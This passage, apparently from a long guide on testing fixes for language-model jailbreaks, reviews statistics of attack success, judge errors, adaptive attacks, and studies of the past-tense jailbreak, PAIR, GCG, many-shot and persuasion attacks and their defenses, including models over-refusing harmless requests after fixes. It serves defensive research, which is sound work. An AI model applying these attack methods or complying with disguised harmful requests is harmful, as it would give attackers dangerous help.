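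4. Hold out harmful requests, then variants, then whole attack families. The tester first tries the known technique on requests that the developer did not use to build the fix. Next come altered forms of the technique, and finally families that the developer left out entirely. The requests should be new at every stage, as in the benchmark from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, which uses separate requests for known attacks and altered ones. Related strategies also have to stay on the same side of the split. StrongREJECT contains several that rely on persuasion, so training on one and testing on another is a level 3 test, even though the strategies have different names.

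5. Measure over-refusal on harmless and borderline requests. Collections of real user queries, such as WildChat, can supply the harmless ones. The borderline ones should match the harmful requests in topic, like the 100 that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used. The tester should report the two results separately. Suppose a fix raises refusals from 1% to 2% of 900 harmless requests and from 10% to 40% of 100 borderline ones. The combined rate rises only from 1.9% to 5.8%, which hides most of the damage.

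6. Have people other than the fix's authors choose the test cases. The authors tend to think of the variants they have already covered. Whoever chooses the cases should do so before seeing any results, and should know which examples went into the fix so that they can avoid them.

The developer can keep the test sets and run them on later versions of the model, as software teams do with regression tests.

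### Calculating the reduction at each level

The relative reduction is the share of an attack's earlier success that the fix has removed:

$$\text{relative reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate after}}{\text{success rate before}}$$

Suppose that a reported technique and its variants both succeeded on 60% of attempts before a fix. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Test (invented numbers) | Before | After | Relative reduction |
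|---|---|---|---|
| Reported technique, new harmful requests (level 2) | 60% | 0.6% | 99% |
| Variants, new harmful requests (level 3) | 60% | 15% | 75% |

Reductions of 99% and 75% leave very different success rates. An attacker who switches from the reported technique to a variant now succeeds 25 times as often. The fix nearly eliminated the reported technique on new subjects but only partly covered its attack family. This result would support a developer's promise of a level 2 fix, but not a promise to fix the whole family.

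We can do the same calculation for Wang and colleagues' results if we count every reply that wasn't safe as a successful attack. Fine-tuning and the team's method both reduced the known attack's success rate on new questions by about 94%. On other attack prompts, fine-tuning reduced the success rate by 33% and the team's method reduced it by 71%.

A tester should report the success rates before and after the fix along with the reduction. A fall from 2% to 0.5% is a 75% reduction, but it may represent only a handful of successful attempts. If the variants hardly worked before the fix, the test provides little evidence about whether the fix covers them.

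Low success rates are also hard to measure precisely. A measured rate of 0.6% could mean three successes in 500 attempts. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.7%, even if the attempts were independent.

An attack that fails in every trial may still have a success rate above zero. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all fail is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so zero successes in $n$ trials rules out only rates above roughly $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After 100 failed trials, the true rate could still be 3%. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.6% takes about 500 trials without a success.

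These trials have to be independent, so repeating a request improves the estimate for that request but adds little information about others. Ten attempts on each of 50 requests make 500 attempts, but they test only 50 requests. If all 500 attempts fail, the fix probably holds for at least 94% of similar requests, since $3/50$ is 6%.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker can usually try again. An attack that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt succeeds at least once in $k$ independent attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A success rate of 1% per attempt therefore gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. In the invented example, the reported technique's 0.6% success rate gives a 45% chance over 100 attempts, and the variants' 15% rate gives an 80% chance over only ten.

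Real attempts aren't independent in this way because some requests succeed easily and others almost never do. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated jailbreak attempts on several leading models with 159 HarmBench requests. Each request followed the formula with its own value of $p$, but the average across requests did not. On most of the models, some requests had such a low chance of success that they kept failing for a very large number of attempts, which slowed the rise of the average.

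For a given average rate, differences between requests can only reduce the chance of at least one success. The 63% figure is therefore an upper limit, which an attack reaches only when every request has a 1% chance. (The limit applies to repeated use of the same attack. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.)

A test with one attempt per request can't show how much an attack's chance of success varies between requests, and it can rank two attacks in the wrong order. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two published attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that was weaker on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Similarly, a fix could sharply reduce success on the first attempt but leave many requests vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying.

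Testing every request 1,000 times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues estimate the result from fewer attempts. They count the successes for each request in a first round of $n$ attempts and use the counts to estimate how the chances vary across requests. A number $\alpha$ describes how many requests have a chance close to zero. When $\alpha$ is small, there are many such requests and success rises slowly. If $S_n$ is the share of requests that succeed at least once in $n$ attempts, the share for a larger number $N$ is approximately

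$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4 (these numbers are also invented). The formula predicts that about 76% will succeed within 1,000. In the researchers' tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 attempts were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. $\alpha$ applies only to the combination of attack, model, judge and requests used to estimate it, so a tester has to estimate it again after the fix.

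*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all $k$ attempts succeed, rather than at least one. This is a sensible way to measure how reliable an attack is, but it can make a weak fix look strong. If a fix lowers the success rate per attempt from 99% to 90%, the chance that 20 independent attempts all succeed falls from 82% to 12%, but an attacker who needs only one success is still almost certain to get it.

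### Errors in sampling

Many tests sample only one reply per prompt, which can be unreliable. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) generated ten replies to each of StrongREJECT's 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open-weight models. A judge scored every reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). For most prompts, all ten replies received about the same score. But for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a single reply could have made the attack look like either a complete failure or a complete success.

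A tester who samples each prompt once before a fix and once after may see a successful attack turn into a refusal purely by chance. Over many prompts chosen without looking at their results, such changes should roughly cancel out. But if the tester keeps only the prompts that succeeded on the first run, some of those successes will have been lucky, so the success rate will tend to fall on a second run even if the model hasn't changed. To avoid this, the tester can select the prompts in one run and measure the old version's success rate in a separate run.

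Tests before and after a fix also have to use the same settings, such as temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of settings. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under nearly all combinations. When they sampled 49 replies per request and counted the request as a success if any reply succeeded, the rate rose with temperature. A developer who lowered the temperature when releasing a fix could therefore see fewer successes over repeated attempts and wrongly credit the fix.

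They also sent 160 published requests to Llama 2 7B Chat exactly as written, without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Another team had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, but the two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A tester should include the plain requests before and after the fix. If they succeed nearly as often as the reported jailbreak over the same number of attempts, the jailbreak was adding little, and a fix aimed at its wording won't remove much of the risk.

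According to *CrispEdit* (2026), a common way of testing model edits revealed the content and length of the correct answer, which made the edits look better than they were. To avoid a similar error, a test of a safety fix should use complete replies that the model generates under normal conditions, with the same instructions and filters that users face.

### Errors in judging

An automated judge can flag a harmless reply or miss a harmful one. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the combined effect. If $s$ is the true success rate, $h$ is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and $f$ is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake, then on average

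$$\text{measured rate} = hs + f(1-s)$$

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones. In the invented example, the true rate for the reported technique falls from 60% to 0.6%, but the measured rate falls from 56% to about 5.5%. The reduction appears to be 90% instead of 99% because the judge's false alarms matter more after a good fix, when nearly all replies are harmless.

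A fix can also look better than it is if it changes the style of the replies. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes such as a different writing style could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose a fix changes only the style. The model still gives harmful replies 60% of the time, but the judge now catches 66% of them instead of 90%. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate of harmful replies falls from 54% to about 40%, so the fix appears to have cut the attack's success rate by about a quarter, although the true rate hasn't changed. Using the same judge before and after the fix doesn't prevent this error. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each system and attack, which here means separately for the old and new versions of the model.

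Some replies appear to comply but contain nothing harmful. A model may agree to help and then give empty advice, or answer a different question. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that when five models rechecked the successes a first judge had flagged, they upheld between 15.5% and 93.8%, depending on the attack and the target.

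*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under five attack methods. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The researchers asked people to label only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, so plain refusals, which are easy to classify, were mostly missing. The study therefore shows that judges are poor at telling real successes from apparent ones, but it doesn't show that they would be near chance on all replies.

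False alarms can change which attack looks strongest. One attack in the study generates up to 10,000 replies per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them, so the judge has many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Their correction multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. If the measured rate is 50% and people agree with 40% of the flags, the corrected rate is 20%. The correction doesn't account for harmful replies the judge missed, so people also need to read some of the replies it marked safe.

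Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On some types of request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

Human labelers need a clear standard too. Labelers in that study marked a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. StrongREJECT's judge also scores whether the reply would be useful. The first standard suits a claim that the model now refuses, and the second a claim that attackers can no longer get real help. A fix can pass one and fail the other, so the tester should choose the standard when stating the intended scope level.

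### Why fixed test sets flatter a fix

Even a carefully scored test can make a fix look better than it is if the attacks never change. The developer may have trained the fix on published attacks or close copies of them. Most published attacks were also written before the fix existed, to beat older models. Attackers can switch methods when a new safeguard blocks them, so a test with unchanging attacks measures how well the fix stops people who don't adapt to it.

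An adaptive tester knows about the fix and changes the attack in response. Researchers learned the importance of this from image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after small changes to it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) describes successful attacks on 13 published defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports a similar result for language models. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 jailbreak and prompt injection defenses tested, although the original reports for most of these defenses gave success rates near zero.

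Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources because they wanted to know whether each defense could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. A defense that fails under those conditions may still stop casual users, and the researchers acknowledge that filters are useful for this. Their results are strong evidence against level 5 claims based on fixed tests, but weaker evidence against the modest claim that a fix stops people who copy a published prompt.

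Fixed tests are still necessary for comparing two versions of a model, since an adaptive tester may attack each version differently. They are also good at exposing failures, because a published variant that gets past the new version is enough to show that the fix doesn't cover that variant. A pass is harder to interpret, since a model can pass fixed tests of its behavior and still be close to behaving harmfully, as Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*.

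For a claim at level 3 or above, a developer should therefore follow the fixed tests with an adaptive one, using authorized testers in a controlled setting. Human testers remain important because, in a subset of cases where Nasr and colleagues compared them with an automated search, the humans as a group beat every defense, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. The researchers recommend telling human testers how the defense works, so that the result doesn't depend on keeping it secret. Independent testers of commercial models rarely get this information, so their failure to break a fix is weaker evidence that the fix works than the same failure by testers who had it.

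An adaptive test has no natural end point, because another tester or another week of work might find a bypass. Testers should therefore report how many people took part, how long they worked, how many attempts they made and what they knew about the fix. Readers can judge how thorough the test was from "Ten testers who had read the fix's documentation found no bypass in 200 hours", but not from "the fix withstood adaptive testing", which could mean that one person tried for an afternoon.

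## What refusal training on a reported attack does to its variants

The past-tense jailbreak is unusually well documented publicly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion published it in 2024, trained a model against it, and measured how the training affected responses to harmless requests. Other researchers have since repeated that fix, tried to repair the fault inside the model, and tested how well refusal training generalizes to attacks it didn't include.

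### The past-tense jailbreak and its fix

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and had a language model reword each one 20 times as a question about the past. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests. With the rewordings, it gave at least one harmful answer to 88% of them, and a single rewording was enough for 57%. The rate with 20 rewordings rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 74% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These rates depend on the judge, and a second automated judge put GPT-4o at 65% instead of 88%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are out of date, but the fix for this attack is still useful evidence about refusal training.

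As a fix, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal. They mixed in ordinary conversations so the model would not learn to refuse everything. Then they attacked the trained model with past-tense versions of the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on 100 borderline requests.

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Ordinary conversations (calculated) | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
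|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

All four versions were trained on the same 394 refusals but on different numbers of ordinary conversations. The version trained on the fewest ordinary conversations refused harmless requests ten times as often as the version trained on the most, so the harmless examples in a fix can matter as much as the harmful ones.

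The fix passed at scope level 2, because the test used new requests with the known technique. With 50 test requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The mildest version removed about two thirds of the attack's success and did little damage. Its attack success and over-refusal rates were both lower than those of Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, which were 27% and 19%.

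The before and after figures don't cover quite the same requests. One judge scored the original model at 47%, which is impossible with 50 requests, so that row of the results must include all 100. The drop is too large for this difference to change the conclusion.

The future tense was the obvious test at level 3. Before the fix, rewording requests as questions about the future succeeded for 25% of them on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 61% on GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the trained models only in the present and past tenses, so their results don't show whether the fix covered other tenses. They also don't report a test on harmless questions about the past, such as those a student might ask for a history essay, though this fix seems most likely to block those by mistake.

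In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) repeated the fix on four small open-weight models, using two of the original mixtures, in which refusals made up 5% and 30% of the training data. They also tested their own method, ASGuard. Each cell in this table gives the past-tense attack success rate, followed by the over-refusal rate.

| Model | Original | 5% refusals | 30% refusals | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
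| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% / 28.9% | 21% / 50.8% | 3% / 80.3% | 8% / 66.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% / 12.9% | 47% / 38.8% | 0% / 98.5% | 8% / 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% / 70.5% | 0% / 89.0% | 0% / 94.9% | 19% / 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% / 43.5% | 21% / 57.9% | 8% / 91.8% | 9% / 69.2% |

The 5% mixture, which had eliminated the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, eliminated it on only one of these models, Gemma. Gemma's score on a standard test of general knowledge also fell from 72 to 43. Smaller training sets may partly explain the weaker results. Park and colleagues used 1,000 examples in total for Llama and Qwen, so a 5% share is about 50 refusals instead of 394. The 30% mixture worked much better against the attack but left three of the four models refusing more than 90% of the harmless requests.

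These over-refusal rates look worse than the earlier ones partly because the test was harder. It used about 1,000 harmless requests that models have trouble distinguishing from harmful ones, and the unmodified Gemma already refused 70.5% of them. Park and colleagues also don't mention setting any of the 100 harmful requests aside for testing, so their attack success rates may show only that the fix works on requests used in training.

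### Repairing one weakness inside the model

ASGuard is an attempt to find and repair the cause of the past-tense weakness, as a software developer would with a bug. It works on attention heads, small components that control how a model combines information from different parts of a text. A model of this size has hundreds of them.

Park and colleagues first compared requests that the model answered once they were rephrased in the past tense with requests that it refused in both tenses. By tracing which components contributed to each reply, they found attention heads that were important only when the jailbreak succeeded, eleven of them in Llama. Next, they learned a set of multipliers that weakened or strengthened the output of those heads so that the model refused. Finally, they trained the whole model on refusals with the multipliers in place, then removed the multipliers. This is meant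 to make the model learn a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the vulnerable heads.

There is some evidence that the researchers found the right components. Switching off the identified heads lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, while switching off randomly chosen heads lowered it by one or two. When they traced the repaired Llama model again, ten of the eleven heads no longer played their earlier role in past-tense jailbreaks.

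The repair had larger side effects than the researchers' term for it, "surgical", suggests. In Llama, the success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 42% to 8%, but over-refusal, the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, more than doubled. In Qwen, over-refusal rose from 12.9% to 70.5%. When the researchers ran the same procedure on ten random heads in Llama, the attack success rate fell even lower, to 5%, but over-refusal reached 89.0%. So most of the protection seems to come from training the model to refuse, whichever heads are involved. Locating the right heads mainly kept the model from refusing even more harmless requests.

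Park and colleagues also tested the repaired Llama model against two attacks not used in the repair. The success rate of GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that defeat refusal, fell from 15% to 1%. That of LogiBreak, which restates requests in the language of formal logic, fell from 30% to 15%. But the repaired model also refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests, which makes these drops weaker evidence that a fix aimed at a single grammatical tense generalizes to other attacks.

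### Attacks that the training left out

In an example of the opposite approach, the team behind the HarmBench benchmark built R2D2 by training an existing open-weight model heavily against one attack family, GCG. Two outside researchers, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, tested R2D2 on a different attack, rewording requests in the past tense. The attack succeeded for 98% of requests, the highest rate among the eight models in their main comparison. Rewording in the future tense succeeded for 94%.

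R2D2 was already weak at refusing, giving harmful answers to 23% of the direct requests. The past-tense figure was also much lower with the second judge, at 56%. The researchers didn't test the same model without its GCG training, so they can't say whether that training helped slightly, did nothing or made matters worse. Still, the result shows that resistance to machine-generated strings wasn't enough to protect the model from attacks in ordinary English.

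Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built SafeEdit, ran a more systematic test in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They started with two Llama 3.1 models that had received no safety training, so they could control what the models learned about refusing. The smaller training set had 800 plain harmful requests with refusals and 2,500 helpful conversations. The larger one had 5,000 such requests and 30,000 conversations. Neither set contained jailbreaks.

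The models were then tested on plain harmful requests, which resembled the training data, and on four kinds of jailbreak, which did not. "Shared prompts" are popular jailbreaks that users posted online. Self Cipher tells the model that it is communicating in code, and the persuasion attack usually sets the request in a fictional or simulated scenario.

| Attack success rate | 8B, smaller set | 8B, larger set | 70B, smaller set | 70B, larger set |
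|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| Shared prompts | 31.5% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Self Cipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |

Training on just 800 examples made both models refuse most plain requests. The larger set made them refuse nearly all of them, but did not reliably help against the jailbreaks. On both models, past-tense attacks succeeded less often but the shared prompts succeeded more often. Persuasion succeeded on only four more of 50 requests on the 8B model, which may be chance. The rise for shared prompts, from 63 to 91 of 200, is less likely to be chance. On three models from other developers, the larger set also raised Self Cipher's success rate, in one case from 56.0% to 87.5%.

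The larger training set also had a lower proportion of harmful requests, about 14% compared with 24% in the smaller set. The additional helpful conversations may have made the models better at following instructions, including the instructions in a jailbreak. The experiment shows that a model trained on six times as many refusals can be more vulnerable to some attacks, but it doesn't show that the additional refusals were the cause.

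Wang and colleagues tested whether these models could refuse the unfamiliar attacks at all. They sampled many replies to each attack and counted the attack as a failure if at least one reply was safe. For the 8B model with the larger training set, sampling 64 replies reduced the success rate from 45.5% to 5.0% for the shared prompts, from 50.0% to 20.0% for past-tense attacks, and from 92.0% to 32.0% for persuasion. The researchers concluded that the models already had the knowledge needed to refuse, but that refusal training had failed to make them use it consistently.

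Requiring only one refusal in 128 attempts is a generous standard, because a model that refuses an attack just 3% of the time will meet it about 98% of the time. The result shows that refusal was possible, but an occasional refusal is weak evidence that the model recognized the harm. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had sampled harmless requests in the same way and found that refusals were much rarer.

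Sometimes refusal training makes an attack harder without eliminating it. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) studied an attack that fills a very long prompt with examples of the behavior the attacker wants. The attack grew predictably more effective as examples were added. After the model was trained to refuse, an attacker needed more examples to get the same result, but each increase in their number helped almost as much as before, so a sufficiently long prompt still worked.

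A retest with prompts of the originally reported length would have made this fix look complete. The fix does protect users if the attack now needs a longer prompt than the model accepts. But a developer who later raises the maximum length could bring the weakness back without changing the refusal training. A regression test for this kind of attack therefore has to use the longest prompts that the current model accepts.

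### Training that carries over further

Refusal training can generalize beyond the examples it uses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two 2024 studies in which the effects of training models on human preferences in English carried over to other languages. A developer who fixes a problem in English may therefore get some of the same protection in French or Korean without adding examples in those languages.

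One of the two studies, by Li, Yong and Bach, was about reducing toxic text, not refusing disguised requests for dangerous information. People have also jailbroken models by writing requests in languages with little training data. Still, changing the language alters every word of a request, while changing the tense alters only a few, so how different two requests look to a person is a poor guide to whether training a model to refuse one will make it refuse the other.

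Another way to get wider coverage is to train a model to think about whether a request is safe before it answers. OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason through the company's written safety policies. OpenAI reported large improvements on its hardest jailbreak tests.

The past-tense attack was an early outside test of this approach. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried it on o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning models, whose training had included reasoning about usage policies. It succeeded for 84% and 78% of requests, about as often as on GPT-4o. The second judge put both figures at 50%. The researchers noticed that many of the replies counted as successes were less useful to an attacker than those from older models. For example, o1 might explain in general terms how people write a certain kind of harmful article instead of writing one. The training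 apparently reduced the harm in each reply more than it reduced the number of requests that got through.

Later versions of the idea have done better. Wang and colleagues kept the harmful requests from their refusal training but replaced the plain refusals with step-by-step reasoning that ended in a refusal. On the 8B model with the larger training set, the success rate of the shared prompts fell from 45.5% to 4.0%, and that of Self Cipher fell from 58.0% to zero. The success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 50% to 17%, and that of persuasion attacks from 92% to 44%. The training data contained no jailbreaks, so the model improved against entire families of attack that the developer had left out.

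The reasoning models also responded better to a later fix. The researchers tested them against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works. PAIR succeeded for 58% of requests on the 70B reasoning model and 94% on the version with ordinary refusal training. The researchers then added a one-sentence instruction to consider safety even in fictional situations. PAIR's success rate fell to 4% on the reasoning model but only to 84% on the other.

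Wang and colleagues tested the models on programming, mathematics and tool use, but did not measure how often they refused harmless requests, so some of the improvement might come from refusing more requests of every kind.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did measure over-refusal. In its method, Answer-Then-Check, the model writes a short summary of the answer it would give, checks that summary against safety policies, and only then replies or refuses. The user sees only the final reply. The reasoning is that a jailbreak can hide the purpose of a request, but the harm tends to become obvious once there is an answer to look at.

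The Answer-Then-Check training set has about 80,000 examples, including jailbreaks from PAIR and three other sources. The baseline is ordinary safety training on WildJailbreak, a large public collection of jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B. Of the attacks listed, only PAIR was in the Answer-Then-Check training data.

| Attack | Original model | Ordinary safety training | Answer-Then-Check | Answer-Then-Check with reinforcement learning |
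|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 73.8% | 67.1% | 30.4% | 3.2% |
| TAP | 57.5% | 39.6% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 33.9% | 32.3% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| DeepInception | 47.6% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Answer-Then-Check did well on the three attacks it had not seen, and it also refused slightly fewer harmless requests. Across three tests, the original model refused 6.7% of them, compared with 5.0% after the basic training and 3.2% after reinforcement learning. This makes the improvement much harder to explain as a general tendency to refuse. However, with reinforcement learning, the average score on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell from 61.9% to 57.6%.

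PAIR was the only attack in the table that also appeared in the training data, yet it remained the most successful against the basic version. This is because PAIR writes new prompts for each model it attacks, so the training examples didn't include the prompts used in the test. TAP and ReNeLLM also adapt to their target. Like PAIR, they use a program to rewrite prompts repeatedly, so they were less new to the model than their names suggest. Cao and colleagues found that leaving PAIR and two other techniques out of the training data weakened the model's resistance to both TAP and ReNeLLM.

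The classifier that judged these tests had also supplied part of the reward during reinforcement learning, so the model could have learned to score well with that classifier in particular. The final model also scored very high with two other judges, which suggests this was not a serious problem.

Cao and colleagues compared Answer-Then-Check, which has a model draft an answer before checking its safety, with their own version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. Their version of deliberative alignment blocked 84.7% of a fixed set of PAIR prompts and 95.5% of persuasion prompts. The basic form of Answer-Then-Check blocked 89.8% and 96.8%, with about the same over-refusal. The gap is small, and OpenAI's implementation might perform differently. This evidence suggests that having a model reason about safety at all matters more than having it draft an answer first.

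The strongest evidence for wide generalization comes from *ATTENTIONSWITCH* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Its method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects 20% of the attention heads and learns when to turn each one's output up or down as the model reads a prompt. In one experiment, the training data consisted of only 15 plain harmful requests, paired with refusals, and 15 harmless ones. The five open-weight models tested then rejected an average of 96.4% of harmful prompts across nine types of attack.

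Even without any defense, the same models rejected about 71% of the attacks, and one of the nine "attacks" is a plain harmful request. Excluding that category, the defense raised the average rejection rate from about 69% to 96%. The attack success rate therefore fell from about 31% to 4%, a relative reduction of nearly 90% on attacks that had not appeared in training. On a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, over-refusal increased only from 8.6% to 10.3%.

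The nine types are also less varied than they sound. Six are automated searches for strings that defeat refusal, and a defense that stops one of these has a good chance of stopping the others. The other three are plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and PAIR, so the nine don't include rewording a request in the past tense.

Most importantly, these tests used fixed prompts. When Obidov and colleagues let GCG and PAIR adapt to the defended models, the average rejection rate for the two attacks was 85.2%, compared with about 95% for fixed prompts from the same attacks. The attacks therefore succeeded nearly three times as often when they could adapt. The undefended models rejected about 59% under the same conditions, so much of the protection survived.

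The same study shows that a high rejection rate can be misleading. Training all of a model's weights in the usual way on 30 examples produced an average rejection rate of 96.1%, almost identical to AttentionSwitch's. But the models trained this way also refused about 82% of the harmless requests with alarming words, and four of the five gave helpful replies to fewer than one in seven ordinary instructions.

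Obidov and colleagues also tested ASGuard, fitting it to a mixture of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. With 30 examples, it raised the average rejection rate only from 71% to 79%. With 120 examples, the rate reached about 86%. Thirty examples may be too few for a method that has to trace the causes of an attack, and the researchers were comparing a rival method with their own.

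### Why some refusals generalize and others don't

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these patterns. More than one could be true, but they lead to different expectations about what a fix will cover.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argue that safety training often covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands. A model learns to read encoded text, rare languages and odd phrasings from its original training data, while its refusal examples are mostly plain requests. They call this mismatched generalization. (They also describe a second cause, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe.)

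If coverage is the problem, adding examples of a missing kind of input should close that gap, as the past-tense fix did. Adding more examples of a kind that the training already covers should do much less, which roughly matches what happened when Wang and colleagues increased the number of plain requests. Cao and colleagues got a benefit from a wider range of jailbreaks, which also fits this explanation.

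Coverage is a weaker explanation for the results of AttentionSwitch, which protected models against disguised requests after training on plain ones. It also doesn't explain why Cao and colleagues got nearly the same results with only 500 examples as with their full dataset. In both cases, the models seem to have already had most of what they needed to refuse, and a small amount of training changed how they used it.

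The theory is also incomplete without a definition of what counts as a different kind of input. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that this depends on how the model represents a request internally. Models tend to represent different languages similarly, so a refusal learned in English also applies to the same request in French. But a model has to represent the past and present tenses differently to understand a sentence, so a refusal learned in one tense may not apply to the other.

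They didn't measure this directly, but later work offers some support. Wang and colleagues plotted a model's internal activations after refusal training and found that the unfamiliar attacks overlapped with helpful requests and lay apart from plain harmful ones. Park and colleagues could tell a request's tense from the activity of a single attention head with up to 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

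The summaries of o1's reasoning instead support the other possible explanation for the past-tense weakness, which is that models treat questions about history as harmless. In successful jailbreaks, o1 often acknowledged that a request might be harmful but complied because the request was about the past.

The future-tense results suggest that the same jailbreak may exploit different weaknesses in different models. On GPT-4o, the future tense succeeded for 61% of requests. Requests about the future are hardly historical, so unfamiliar phrasing probably explains much of the weakness. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the future tense succeeded for only 5%, compared with 53% for the past tense, which fits the historical explanation better. A developer who copies another company's fix could therefore be addressing the wrong weakness.

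Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. A token is a word or part of a word, and models write one token at a time. If a reply starts with a refusal, the model continues to refuse, but if it starts by complying, the training does little to make the model stop.

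Refusal's dependence on the first few tokens of the reply helps explain why refusal training can be so easy to get around. The past-tense fix used the same short refusal for all 394 examples, so the model only had to learn when to begin with those words. This dependence also fits the results from repeated sampling, since the first few tokens could easily change from one attempt to the next. It may also explain why reasoning helps, since a model that reasons first has considered the request before its reply begins. Cao and colleagues found that Answer-Then-Check was more resistant than ordinary safety training to attacks that supply the opening of the reply.

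But shallow refusals can't be the full explanation. The theory describes what happens after a reply has started well or badly. It doesn't explain why a past-tense question leads to a bad start when the same question in another language often doesn't. It also has trouble explaining why the past tense still worked on the o1 models, which reasoned before replying.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on one direction, a particular pattern in a model's internal activations. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this pattern, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

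A shared signal like this would explain how training on 15 plain requests can protect a model against attacks that look nothing like them. Any training that strengthens the signal, or makes it easier to trigger, would affect every request that comes close to triggering it. Some of those requests are harmless, which would also explain why over-refusal so often rises along with protection.

Different attacks may interfere with the same refusal signal by different routes. In Llama, Park and colleagues identified eleven vulnerable attention heads for the past-tense attack, four for GCG and two for LogiBreak, and only one head appears on more than one of these lists. If the routes do differ, repairing one would leave the others open, while repairing the signal itself would protect against far more attacks but risk making the model refuse more harmless requests.

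ASGuard's results are consistent with either kind of repair. The version built against the past-tense attack reduced GCG's success rate to 1%, as did a version built against GCG, although the two targeted almost entirely different attention heads. The past-tense version may have accidentally blocked the mechanism GCG uses as well, but its over-refusal rate of 66.8% suggests that it mostly made the model more likely to refuse in general.

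## What added classifiers and filters do to variants

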